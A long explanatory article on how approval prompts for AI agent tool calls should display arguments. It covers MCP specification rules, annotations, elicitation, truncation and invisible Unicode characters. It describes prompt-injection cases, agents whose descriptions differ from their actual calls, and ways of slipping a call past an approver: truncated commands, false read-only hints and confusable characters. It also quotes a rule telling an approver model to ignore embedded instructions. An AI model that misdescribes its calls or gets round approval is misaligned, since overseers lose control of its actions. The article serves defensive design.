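# How AI agent approval prompts should display the arguments of a tool call

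## How a proposed tool call reaches the person who approves it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending an email, running a command or writing a file. Many applications that run agents pause before such an action and open an approval prompt, a dialog in which someone allows or refuses it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approvals of this kind in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026. The usefulness of an approval depends heavily on what the prompt displays, because someone who sees only a one-line summary or half of a web address may be agreeing to something other than what the software is about to do.

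### What a tool call is

A language model only produces output and, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own". To act, it emits a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. An argument is a named value, such as a recipient, a path or a command. The developer supplies the list of available tools beforehand, each with a schema that fixes which arguments the tool takes and their types. The model picks a tool and fills in the values. The client, which is the application that runs the agent, then reads the request and either carries it out or forwards it.

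In Anthropic's own interface, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call has an identifier for matching up the result later, the tool's name, and an input object that fits the schema. The Model Context Protocol is a standard through which separate programs, called servers, offer tools to clients, and its form is much the same: Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines a request that carries a name and an object of arguments. Here is an invented call in that form, from an agent working on a company's quarterly figures:

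```json
{
  "name": "upload_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "reports/q3.csv",
    "url": "https://files.example.net/in?folder=finance%2Fq3",
    "note": "cTMgdG90YWxz"
  }
}
```

Web addresses encode a slash as `%2F`, so the folder is `finance/q3`. The note is in base64, a way of writing arbitrary bytes as ordinary letters and digits, and it decodes to "q3 totals". Nothing here is harmful, but few people could read the encoded note, so most would have to take it on trust.

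### From the model's output to execution

When the model has produced this call, nothing has left the machine yet. The client first applies checks that need no person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies them in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in the documentation of its Agent SDK:

1. Hooks, which are the developer's own checks, run first and can deny the call outright.
2. A matching deny rule stops the call, whatever a hook has returned.
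3. A matching ask rule sends the call to the approval step, even in the mode that otherwise approves nearly everything.
4. The permission mode, a global setting, may approve the call (one mode approves file edits in the working directory, for instance) or pass it on.
5. A matching allow rule approves the call without a prompt.
6. Whatever remains goes to a callback, a function in the application that has to return a decision. The approval prompt belongs here.

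Even an excellent approval prompt covers only part of what an agent does. An allow rule that lists `upload_file` by name alone approves every ordinary upload, of any file to any address, without showing an approver the arguments. Other calls run where the client cannot intercept them. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and these calls have usually finished before the application receives the response.

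Execution pauses at the callback, indefinitely if necessary. The application receives the tool's name and input and must draw the approval dialog itself. The sample in Anthropic's guide to approvals prints the request in a terminal and treats any answer other than "y" as a refusal. The application can also return a changed input, which runs in place of the original, or save a rule so that later matching calls skip the prompt.

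OpenAI's interface for outside servers splits the same exchange into separate messages. According to OpenAI's *MCP servers*, the interface by default asks for approval before sending any data to such a server. It returns an approval request with an identifier, the tool's name, a label for the server and the arguments. The developer's code replies with that identifier and true or false. If the answer is true, the call goes out, and the record of it again includes the arguments. The arguments arrive as JSON text inside a JSON string, so the quotation marks in the upload call would appear with backslashes unless the client decoded the string before displaying it. The reply repeats only the identifier, so the person approves the right call only if the client displayed the arguments that came with that identifier.

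Once the approver allows the call, the client runs the function itself or sends the request to the server. The result goes back to the model, which continues working. If the approver is slow to respond, the system has to store the call. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company systems, saves the tool's name, its parameters and a risk assessment in a snapshot, lets the agent do other work, and resumes from the snapshot so that the parameters cannot change in the meantime. A refusal also goes back to the model. According to Anthropic, if the approver adds a comment to a "No" in Claude Code, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues working, but a "No" without a comment at a prompt from the main conversation stops the turn.

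The approver is not always a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in Codex, the company's coding agent, that routes approval requests to a separate reviewer agent. Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a classifier model allows or blocks actions such as shell commands and network requests before they run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company announced in August that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. A survey by Wang, Li and Tian concluded that no deployed system trusted a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That was a fair description in April but soon became outdated, although Claude Code still applies its deny and ask rules before the classifier.

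A model that approves tool calls needs to see the true arguments, just as a person does. It should also be told not to follow instructions inside them, because it might act on a stray order in a note field that a human reader would just find odd. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approver for coding agents that receives the user's task, the session history, the raw command and a report of the command's effects. It is told to treat all of this as evidence and not to follow any instructions found there.

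### What the approver has to find out

In the upload call, `reports/q3.csv` is a relative path, so which file it refers to depends on the folder the agent is working in. The name might also be a symbolic link, an entry that points to a file somewhere else. The call sends the file to a finance folder on the host `files.example.net`, which may or may not belong to the company. It also sends a note, which is readable only after someone decodes it.

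None of the three arguments shows whether the user wanted the call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the call would send the auditor the raw rows, which the user had forbidden.

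An approver has to know what the user allowed, exactly what is about to happen, and how the earlier steps connect the two. Hossain and colleagues call a violation "local" if it is visible in the call alone, such as a forbidden recipient, and "cumulative" if it is visible only in the history. Their proposed interface therefore quotes the user's original restriction, lists the exact pending call, states the combined effect of the call and its history in one sentence, and links that sentence to the recorded events.

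Displaying arguments well can help the approver catch local violations but can do little about cumulative ones. For example, however the prompt displays the path `reports/q3.csv`, it won't show whether the file holds totals or every customer's invoices. The wider review still depends on the display, because tracing where a file came from is useless if the prompt shows the wrong file.

### Where an approval can go wrong

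Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, trace approval failures to what the person is shown, what the person's device signs, and what the system executes afterwards. By their reading, none of the ten agent runtimes they audited produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify. For ordinary clients, the second point therefore becomes a question of what the approver's "yes" covers.

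If a prompt reads "Upload the Q3 report to the finance folder" and leaves out the host, the person approves a vaguer call than the one that will run. A prompt can also show every argument correctly, but the approval is too broad if the button grants `upload_file` for the rest of the session. The next upload then runs under the same approval, even with a different file and address. Even when the display and the button are both sound, the client may fetch the arguments again from storage when it runs the call, after something has altered them. Kodathala and colleagues found runtimes in use that permit such a change.

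Fixing one part of the approval process does not fix the others. Tying an approval to a specific call does little good if nobody could read that call, and a well-designed display doesn't help much when the approve button grants everything.

### Why the agent's own account will not do

The agent can write the approval prompt itself. It has the context, and a plain sentence is easier to read than JSON. However, the model generates the sentence and the call as two separate outputs, and nothing ensures that the sentence matches the call, which is the only part that runs.

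An agent's description of a tool call can differ from the call's actual arguments by mistake. A survey by Wang, Li and Tian lists hallucination and misconfiguration among the causes of misdirected agents. An agent might take the upload address from an outdated document and still write "uploading to your finance folder", because that was the task.

Prompt injection can also make the description differ from the call. This is text in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's result, that steers the agent away from what its user asked. The vendor's note in the invoice case was an example. OpenAI warns developers that malicious servers may include such hidden instructions. Injection can affect everything the agent writes afterwards, including its description of the call. The description is therefore least dependable when the approver's check matters most, which seems to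 be the decisive argument against relying on it.

OpenAI's post on why Codex uses a separate agent for review describes a problem that can arise without an attacker. Developers optimize the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. OpenAI's argument is about who should decide whether to approve a tool call, but it applies about as well to who should word the approval request.

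Kodathala and colleagues observe that if the agent supplies the text, the person approves a description rather than an action. They propose trusted rendering, in which code that the agent cannot alter builds the display from the actual call. Hossain and colleagues similarly use a recorder that captures the calls the agent issues and ignores its account of them. Both designs can still include the agent's explanation. Kodathala and colleagues keep it on the card, collapsed by default and labeled as untrusted.

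### What a display has to do

These failures suggest five requirements. A prompt that meets them all gives the approver a chance to know what they are approving, but they can still approve a harmful call that the prompt presents truthfully. Here, *c* is the call and *D*(*c*) is what the approver sees.

- The display is complete: every argument in *c* appears in *D*(*c*). Some designers would show less. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) sketches a review screen with decision-relevant evidence only, such as the tool, the operation, the target resources, numerical limits and the destination. The upload's note might well drop off that screen, though its text presumably leaves the machine along with the file. Somebody has to decide in advance what is relevant, and an argument left out on those grounds is one that nobody checks.

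- It is faithful to the call. Client code computes *D*(*c*) from *c*, and text from the agent stays inside an area labeled as such.

- Different calls look different. If *c* ≠ *c*′, then *D*(*c*) ≠ *D*(*c*′), a property mathematicians call injectivity. The line "Upload q3.csv to files.example.net" fails here, because it would be identical for `folder=finance/q3` and `folder=public/q3`. Printing every argument gets most of the way, but values of different types can still look alike on screen. Kodathala and colleagues therefore mark types and use quotation marks, so that the logical value true and the word "true" never appear the same.

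- A person can read it in the time available. This is a separate demand. A digest, a short fingerprint computed from the call, would differ for practically any two calls and would mean nothing to the approver. Readability also pulls against completeness once an argument runs to thousands of lines, and time is short: Wang and colleagues note that a single request to refactor a login module can set off dozens of prompts. Kodathala and colleagues cap long values, with a visible control to expand them and a line that flags the risk.

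- What the approver saw is what runs. If *c*\* is the call that finally executes, then *c*\* = *c*, and one "yes" pays for one execution. If an argument changes after the review, the client has to refuse the call or ask again.

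## What the Model Context Protocol asks clients to show

Many clients and servers use the Model Context Protocol, so a display rule in its specification would reach further than one in any single product. The specification has included guidance on approval since its first version, in November 2024. Under this guidance, a client should ask the user for approval and show the tool's inputs before sending them. How to show them is almost entirely up to the client, except when a server is being installed on the user's own machine.

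### SHOULD and MUST

The specification capitalizes some verbs, following a convention from internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and a client that breaks it does not conform. SHOULD marks a strong recommendation, which a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. In lower case, these words have only their everyday meaning.

The overview page of the Model Context Protocol (2025) says applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This sounds stricter than anything on the tools page, but the "must" is in lower case. The overview also states that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

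### Five versions of the tools page

The specification names its versions by date. These are the additions that bear on approval:

| Version | Addition |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | Human-in-the-loop warning, confirmation prompts, showing tool inputs |
| 2025-03-26 | Tool annotations, with the rule that clients distrust them by default |
| 2025-06-18 | Elicitation, and a page of security best practices |
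| 2025-11-25 | URL mode for elicitation, and recommended characters for tool names |
| 2026-07-28 | Elicitation requests inside the result of a tool call, and advice on tools that share a name |

The original tools page of the Model Context Protocol has a warning that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. Applications SHOULD also make clear which tools the model can use, indicate visibly when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. Under the page's security considerations, clients SHOULD prompt for confirmation on sensitive operations, and they SHOULD "show tool inputs to the user before calling the server", to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. All of this wording was still in the protocol in July 2026.

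The words "before calling the server" matter because the call contains the arguments. If another company runs the server, sending the call discloses them to that company, whatever the tool does next. In that case, even a search tool that changes no data discloses a customer's name if the query contains it.

The wording is otherwise vague. One line recommends confirmation for "operations" and another for "sensitive operations", which the page doesn't define. "Tool inputs" could mean all of them in full or only the first few words of each. The page also doesn't specify that the inputs should appear in the confirmation prompt, so a client that lists the arguments in a side panel and then asks "Allow `upload_file`?" in a separate dialog arguably follows both recommendations.

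Later versions changed what an approver might read around the arguments. In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), tool names SHOULD contain only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, which would keep out lookalike letters from other alphabets. A tool may also have a display title, which is free text, so it would be safer for a prompt to show the name as well. The protocol's current text warns that two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. A client that combines tools from several servers SHOULD tell them apart, for instance with a prefix, and SHOULD NOT rely on the name a server gives itself, since another server may use the same one. This advice is about collisions between tools, but an approver also needs to know which server a tool belongs to, because the name `upload_file` doesn't identify the tool if two servers offer it.

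Other advice in the current text makes an approver's work harder. Servers that keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket, should return an identifier for it, preferably an opaque one like `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model then passes that identifier back as an argument, so a prompt for a checkout call could show the whole argument and the approver would still not know what was in the basket. A server can also mark arguments for copying into the headers of a web request, where proxies can read them. Server developers SHOULD NOT mark passwords or personal data this way, but the tools page has no advice for clients about showing users which arguments are exposed to proxies.

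### Tool annotations and their defaults

A tool annotation is a server's own hint about how its tool behaves. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog sets out the four behavioral hints, their defaults and the uses a client might make of them:

| Annotation | Question | Default | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | Skip the prompt if true |
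| `destructiveHint` | If it changes things, can it destroy as well as add? | true | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

If a server supplies no annotations, the client should assume by default that the tool makes changes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external systems. Many servers supply none, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

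During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked how a client could use a flag that can't be trusted. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. As a compromise, the specification defines all annotations as hints, which clients MUST consider untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give them.

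The MUST is needed because a client that trusts the hint might skip the prompt when an unknown server labels a tool read-only. That saves the user a click if the label is true, but if it is false, the tool may delete files before anyone has seen the call. A malicious server would choose the label that avoids the prompt, so the label is no evidence that the prompt is unnecessary. A client can, however, safely add a warning when an unknown server calls its own tool destructive, although too many false alarms would teach people to click past them.

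The word "trusted" weakens this requirement because, according to the same post, most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust. On that reading, anyone who adds a server found on the internet has marked its hints as trusted, so the MUST gives them very little protection.

Even accurate annotations have limits, because they describe a tool and not a particular call. If `upload_file` only ever adds files, its server could correctly label it non-destructive and open-world, and the label would be the same whether the file went to `files.example.net` or to a stranger's machine. The problem is worse for tools that do several things. In a proposal on GitHub, SamMorrowDrums (2025) gives the example of `manage_files`, which must be labelled destructive even when it only reads, so users see needless prompts. He proposes a new request, `tools/resolve`, with which a client could ask for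 annotations that fit the intended arguments. The client would still rely on the server to answer accurately. And if the client sends the real arguments, the server has them before anyone has approved the call, which is what the advice on showing inputs is meant to prevent.

As of March 2026, five open proposals would add annotations or something similar, including one from GitHub and OpenAI staff on trust and data sensitivity. The blog advises client developers to use untrusted annotations for the interface and to rely on deterministic controls, such as limits on network access, for safety guarantees.

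### The "sensitive" flag

In February 2025, an earlier and simpler proposal from bilby91 (2025), in *[proposal] Add sensitive flag for the Tool*, suggested that a server should be able to mark a tool as sensitive, so that clients would always ask before calling it. The developer's company, Crunchloop, built servers that let its customers' staff use their own internal platforms. It had been relying on a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to make the model ask for confirmation, but the model didn't always ask.

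The `sensitive` flag never made it into the specification, and neither the November 2025 nor the July 2026 definition of a tool includes it. An early reply on GitHub pointed to two similar discussions already under way, and the four annotations arrived the following month.

The proposal's one real advantage was that the flag could only add a prompt, so a client could have obeyed it without trusting the server. But a tool without the flag would have counted as non-sensitive, so a careless or malicious server author could have avoided the mandatory prompt by leaving the flag out. Leaving out `destructiveHint` has the opposite effect.

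### The one case with a strict display rule

A local server is a program that runs on the user's computer, and the client needs a command to start it. Some clients offer one-click installation, in which a link or button supplies that command. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) objected that such a client could run the command without showing it to the user. This proposal, Specification Enhancement Proposal 1024 (SEP-1024), now has the status "Final".

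Before a client with one-click installation runs any such command, it MUST open a dialog that shows the exact command "without truncation", including all arguments and parameters, and clearly warns that the operation may be dangerous. It MUST require deliberate approval, such as clicking a button, and let the user cancel. It MUST NOT proceed without consent.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* repeats these requirements and adds that clients SHOULD highlight risky patterns in the command, such as `sudo` (run with administrator rights), `rm -rf` (delete a folder and everything in it), network operations, and access to files outside the expected folders. Clients SHOULD also warn when a command touches a sensitive location, such as the folder that holds the user's login keys, and point out that the server will run with the same privileges as the client. The page also recommends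 running the server in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach.

The guidance for ordinary tool calls is much thinner:

| | One-click installation | Ordinary tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Asking first | MUST, every time | SHOULD; one line limits it to sensitive operations |
| Content | MUST show the exact command and all arguments, uncut | SHOULD show "tool inputs" |
| Warning | MUST | No rule |
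| Highlighting | SHOULD, for dangerous patterns | No rule |
| Refusal | MUST stop the installation | A person SHOULD be able to deny the call |

There are reasons to treat installation more strictly than tool calls. It happens rarely, so a long dialog is a small burden, whereas an agent may make dozens of calls in an afternoon. It also brings in new code from a source the user may know nothing about. But the distinction is hard to justify for tools that run shell commands, because the danger is in the command, however it arrives. An agent with such a tool can propose the same command that an installation link would contain, and it would run with much the same privileges. Yet the installation dialog must show every character of the command, while the approval prompt may shorten it.

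The *Security Best Practices* page is similarly exact about another consent screen, which a server shows when it acts as a go-between for another company's service and has to ask the user whether a given client may have access. The screen MUST name the client, list the specific permissions, and show the address that will receive the access tokens. The server MUST reject a request if its address differs from the registered one. These rules cover much of what a good approval prompt needs, including the destination and a refusal when the destination changes, but the tools page has no equivalent for `upload_file`.

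Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command despite the installation dialog's warning, that a skilled attacker may write a command that looks legitimate, and that clients may implement the dialog badly. These objections apply to any approval prompt, and he didn't treat them as reasons for a weaker rule.

### When the server asks the questions

Elicitation lets a server request input from the user through the client. An elicitation request can look a lot like an approval prompt, but its text comes from the server.

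Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists elicitation as a feature added in June 2025. It has had two modes since November of that year. In form mode, the server sends a message and a schema for the answer, and the client draws a form. In URL mode, the server directs the user to a web address for sensitive interactions that must not pass through the client, according to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025). The proposal for URL mode on the Model Context Protocol site lists three uses that forms could not serve: collecting credentials, authorizing access to an outside service, and handling payments.

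Until July 2026, a server could send an elicitation request to the client on its own initiative. Now, according to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the server responds to a request by stating what it still needs, and the client collects the answers and resends the original request with them. In the specification's example, a weather tool asks for the user's GitHub name partway through a call. The client has already sent the call's arguments to the server when the form appears, so an elicitation can't show them to the user beforehand.

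Kodathala and colleagues tested form mode with version 2.3.0 of the protocol's Python software development kit (SDK). The SDK passed the server's message to the client unchanged. Two payments with different amounts and recipients could produce identical requests, and the user's answer was not tied to either payment.

They also report that the specification directs sensitive interactions to URL mode and recommends that clients limit how often a server may ask, so the results concern form mode and the clients that display it. This is a fair defense of the specification, but it leaves open whether a plain confirmation counts as sensitive. According to a guide by Vercel, a hosting company, the current specification bars form mode from collecting passwords, API keys, access tokens and payment credentials. A form that asks "Send this payment?" and takes a yes or no collects none of these, so a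 server author in a hurry could easily decide that it isn't sensitive.

URL mode also solves a different problem, which is keeping secrets away from the client. That is valuable, but the mode moves the question to a web page that the client cannot check against the call. The user probably benefits if the page belongs to their bank, but if it belongs to whoever runs the server, the same party still writes the question. URL mode also isn't always available. According to the Model Context Protocol, a client that declares support for elicitation without naming a mode supports only forms, and a server MUST NOT send it requests in any other mode.

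A related standard, the Agent Client Protocol, adopted both modes and requires that clients MUST identify the agent that is asking. For URL mode, they MUST also display the target host and obtain consent before opening the URL. These rules help the user judge who is asking and where a link leads, but they don't ensure that the server's question accurately describes what the server will do. A client therefore still needs to show its own prompt, built from the call's arguments, before it sends the call.

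### What the protocol leaves open

The tools page has no rules on long values, decoding, highlighting or diffs. A client could follow every recommendation on the page and still show the upload call with the web address cut off before the folder name, the note left in base64, and the host not highlighted. It could print `reports/q3.csv` without working out which file that is. For a tool that rewrites a file, it could show 400 lines of new text without marking the two that differ.

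The tools page also does not link the user's approval to the call that the client then sends. The sample request in the July announcement on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog contains the tool's name, its arguments, and metadata that identify the client and the protocol version. It has no field for an approval, so a server has no standard way to check whether anyone saw the call. When a client repeats a call to supply answers elicited from the user, the repeated call also includes state that the server wrote. The tools page does not specify whether the earlier approval covers the repeated call.

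There are good reasons to leave all this to clients. An approval prompt may appear in a terminal, on a phone or in a company's review queue, and a layout that suits one would be useless in another. The protocol governs messages between programs, and no message can prove what was on a screen. Its users also disagree about what they want. According to the March post on the Model Context Protocol blog, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more annotations than exist today. A MUST requirement to ask a person before every call would put those developers in violation of the protocol. A new way of disguising an argument can also spread faster than the protocol is updated, since new versions now come out every six months.

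One reason not to leave the display to each client is the precedent of SEP-1024, which regulates a display in some detail without prescribing a layout or changing any message between client and server. The maintainers adopted it even though the protocol can't enforce it. The present arrangement also tends to leave no one clearly responsible for the display. In the audit by Kodathala and colleagues, every runtime with structured arguments left their rendering to the developer who built on it, and the specification gives that developer one line about "tool inputs". A user who moves between two clients can't assume that both show the same information before the user clicks "Allow".

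These arguments apply to some gaps more than others. How to draw a diff or which part of an address to highlight depends on the screen and the tool, so clients should probably decide. Whether users can see every argument in full doesn't depend on the screen in the same way. A rule requiring this could be conditional, like SEP-1024's rule on installation: if a client asks for approval of a call, it MUST make every argument available in full, taken from the call itself. The rule wouldn't affect agents that run without prompts, and a phone could still fold a long value behind a control that expands it. The objection about enforcement would remain, but it applies equally to the installation rule.

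## Showing every argument in full

An approval prompt can show the whole call only if the client builds the prompt from the finished call, after filling in its own defaults and before sending anything. Some prompts show no arguments at all. In July 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, filed a bug report on the company's forum titled *Reading content of mcp tool calls*. The user complained that the prompt for a database query showed only the tool's name, with no way to see the query, and said that earlier versions had displayed it.

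A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Print one row for each argument in the finished call, including any that the client added.
2. Add a row for each optional argument that the call leaves out, and mark it as not set.
3. Give the type of each value, and put quotation marks around text.
4. Keep the client's own labels in a place where nothing written by the agent or the server can appear.
5. Replace characters that would be invisible, or would rearrange the text, with visible codes, and flag them.
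6. If a value is too long to show at once, state its length and let the approver open the rest.

Suppose the invented `upload_file` tool also takes `overwrite`, which the client sets to true unless the agent chooses otherwise, and `expires_days`, which this call leaves out. The prompt might look like this:

```
Tool: upload_file      Server: office-files

Arguments (values come from the agent unless marked)
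  arg.path          text        "reports/q3.csv"
  arg.url           text        "https://files.example.net/in?folder=finance%2Fq3"
  arg.note          text        "cTMgdG90YWxz"
  arg.overwrite     true/false  true      (added by this app)
  arg.expires_days  number      not set   (server's stated default: 30)
```

A client is most likely to omit the last two rows because the agent wrote neither argument. But `overwrite` is sent with the call like any other argument, and it may determine whether last week's file is replaced. The unset argument isn't sent, and its effect depends on the server. A server can publish a default in the tool's schema and then not follow it, so the prompt should label the value as the server's stated default. If a tool has forty optional arguments, the prompt can group the unset ones under a single line, such as "37 optional arguments not set", that expands into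 a list.

A client that shows only the arguments it recognizes could send an unexpected one without displaying it. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway avoids this by refusing any call with an argument that the tool's schema doesn't list. If a tool has no schema, the gateway always asks for approval and flags the missing schema.

### Types, quotation marks and labels

Quotation marks around text values let the approver distinguish text from other types. In Python and JavaScript, any non-empty text counts as true in a simple test. If the agent sends the text `"false"` for `overwrite` instead of the logical value `false`, a carelessly written server may overwrite the file, and the approver can't notice the error if the prompt prints both as `false`. Empty text, a null and a missing argument also need to look different from one another. Quotation marks also reveal trailing spaces. The client has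 to put a backslash before any quotation mark or backslash inside the value, or the value could appear to end early.

Long numbers can change when displayed, even if the agent made no mistake. JavaScript keeps about 16 significant digits in an ordinary number, so a web page that parses the account number 9007199254740993 for display will show it ending in 2 instead of 3. The page should copy the digits from the call's text.

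Argument names need as much suspicion as values. In the Model Context Protocol, the server's author chooses the names, and the model can invent more if the schema permits extra fields. If the client printed a name like `Verified recipient` in the same style as its own labels, it would look as if the client had verified the recipient. Kodathala and colleagues therefore confine argument names to a separate section of the card and prefix each one with a fixed `arg.`, as in the example above.

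Cosmos, a project for building blockchains, at first planned to send lines of plain text to hardware wallets, the small devices on which people check and sign cryptocurrency payments. According to Cosmos (2022), this proved awkward, partly because the text and the signals for structuring it shared one channel. The design now uses structured screens, each with separate fields for a title and its content, so a device doesn't have to work out where a label stops and a value starts. An approval prompt gets the same benefit if the client passes argument names and values to the display as separate items instead of joining them into one string.

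### Values that do not fit

Suppose the agent proposes a command of 6,000 characters. On an 80-column terminal it fills 75 lines, which is about three screens of 24 lines, and more once the question itself takes up part of each screen. Ordinary prose of that length runs to about 1,000 words and takes perhaps four minutes to read. A command is usually slower going. The client has four main ways to handle it:

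| Treatment | What the approver gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cutting | The first lines, with no sign that there are more | The approver can't know that anything is missing |
| Scrolling | The whole value in a small window | The approver may decide from the first windowful |
| Collapsing | Part of the value, its full length and an expand control | The approver may never expand it |
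| Required expansion | The same, but "Allow" works only after the value is open | It slows down every long call, and opening isn't reading |

There is no good reason to shorten an argument without marking the cut, because the approver then also approves hidden text they had no reason to look for. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a security advisory database, released versions of the agent OpenClaw before 2026.5.18 could show a shortened command for approval and then run the full one.

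Scrolling keeps everything in the dialog, but many systems hide the scroll bar until someone scrolls, so a 75-line command with 20 lines visible can look like it is only 20 lines long. A line count, such as "lines 1–20 of 75", is a simple fix.

Collapsing suits some arguments better than others. An approver who knows that a message body is the quarterly report can reasonably skim it, but the last few words of a shell command can change what the rest does. If the client must shorten a command, it should show the beginning and the end and indicate how much text is missing between them. Recipients, web addresses and paths are seldom long enough to need shortening, and shortening them hides what the approver most needs to check.

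Requiring users to expand an argument before they can approve the call seems worth the delay for commands but hard to justify for message bodies. People will learn to click "expand" and then "Allow" without reading in between. The requirement then ensures only that the text was on the screen, and it annoys users a little each time, so it should apply to few calls.

A marked cap is weaker than the "without truncation" rule that the Model Context Protocol sets for installing local servers. A scrolling window arguably complies with that rule, because the whole command is in the dialog. A cap with an expand control doesn't, at least until the approver expands the command. With a cap of 400 characters, the first view shows less than 7% of the 6,000-character command, and any two commands of the same length that share those 400 characters look identical. In the earlier notation, *D*(*c*) ≠ *D*(*c*′)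 holds for such a pair only in the expanded view.

If two values look the same when shortened, the client could distinguish them by printing a digest of the full value beside each shortened one. Cosmos' *ADR 050* (2021), the design document for the wallet display, permits this for byte strings longer than 32 bytes if others can easily compute the digest themselves. The digest helps only approvers who have another digest to compare it with, such as that of a file they have already reviewed.

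Cosmos also puts rarely useful details on "expert" screens, which a user sees only on request. Its designers concede that a complex transaction can still produce a very long display, and that some users "might just skip some screens and blind sign".

### What a short display leaves out

In a simulation that Kodathala and colleagues published in October 2026, injected calls succeeded at a rate of 0.06 when the display showed every argument and 0.20 when it showed only the payee and the amount, as in bank transaction signing. They were testing a version of the idea that, if people skip long displays, a client might do better to show only the fields that matter. They took 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected instruction from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and ran the resulting calls through their gateway. They attribute the gap to emails whose subject, body or extra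 recipient never appeared on the short display.

The approver was simulated, however. It read the most prominent fields and missed differences at assumed rates, such as 0.2 for a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign and 0.05 for a plainly different host. Other rates would change the gap. A second simulated approver, which never missed a visible difference, let through 0.05 with the short display and 0.03 with the full card, in a run where the agent also lied about its calls. The extra arguments may therefore help mostly by giving the approver more chances to catch something they overlooked.

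The comparison is also a little unfair to the short display, which comes from payments. On the banking tasks, the approver that never missed anything did almost equally well with both displays, at 0.01 and 0.00. But an email has no amount, and the dangerous part may be in the body, so a developer who wants a short display would have to choose the fields separately for each tool. It seems safer to put the important fields at the top and show the rest below.

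### Characters that do not show

An approver may not see every character of a value even when the prompt prints them all. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, includes some characters that are invisible and others that change the order in which their neighbors are displayed. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), a guide for programming languages and code editors, describes the basic problem as different lines of code looking the same on screen. Different commands or paths can look the same to an approver too.

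Several kinds of character need attention:

- **Control characters** are 65 codes inherited from older standards, and Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* leaves the function of most of them to other standards. A terminal may act on such a code instead of printing it, for instance by moving the cursor back over text already on the line.

- **Line breaks** come in several forms, and programs disagree about which ones count. An approver may see one line where the program that runs the command sees two. The Unicode Consortium's advice to editors is to treat every recognized form as a break on screen and never to drop one. A prompt can go further and number the lines.

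- **Invisible format characters** include zero-width spaces and variation selectors, which choose between forms of the preceding character. There are 256 variation selectors, and according to Unicode Consortium's *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling*, most have no visible effect in almost all contexts.

- **Direction marks** control how text that runs right to left, such as Arabic or Hebrew, mixes with text that runs left to right. In one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, two such marks make an instruction look like its opposite.

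The usual remedy is to escape these characters, or print a visible code in their place. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a note on a change to the program, its approval prompts now print invisible format characters as codes of the form `\u{...}`, so a zero-width space appears as `\u{200b}`. The client should also add a warning, because a code in the middle of a long value is easy to miss. If the client doesn't double the backslashes already in the text, someone can type the eight characters `\u{200b}` and get the same display as a zero-width space.

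Escaping also makes values longer. Three thousand escaped zero-width spaces would take up 24,000 characters, or 300 lines of the terminal. Kodathala and colleagues collapse runs of blank characters into a marker with a count. The marker should also name the character, so that readers can tell runs of different characters apart.

#### Keeping other languages readable

The client should decide which characters to escape by their kind, and show the visible letters, accents and punctuation of every script unchanged. A cautious developer might instead escape everything outside the basic Latin alphabet. The Greek name Ελένη would then appear as `\u{395}\u{3bb}\u{3ad}\u{3bd}\u{3b7}`, 35 characters that encode the full name but that hardly any Greek speaker could check.

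Deleting the invisible characters would be worse, because the display would no longer match the call. Some of them are also needed in ordinary writing. According to *Unicode Format-Control Characters*, a section of the JavaScript standard, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner make "necessary distinctions" in certain languages. Persian uses the non-joiner to stop letters from joining within a word. A client could escape both characters in commands, paths and web addresses, but let them take effect in a message body when they fall between letters of a script that needs them. It should still state how many the body contains and offer a view that reveals them.

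Banning direction marks wouldn't solve the ordering problem either. In another of the Unicode Consortium's examples, which contains no such marks, a program loop written with two Hebrew letters appears to run from the first letter of the alphabet to the last, but the code has them the other way round. The recommended solution is to isolate each piece of text so that right-to-left letters in one piece can't reorder the next. On a web page, the client does this by putting each argument name and each value in its own element and setting that element's `dir` attribute to fix its direction. Numbers always run left to right. For comments in code, the Unicode Consortium takes the direction from the first letter that has one (`dir="auto"`), which would suit a message body too.

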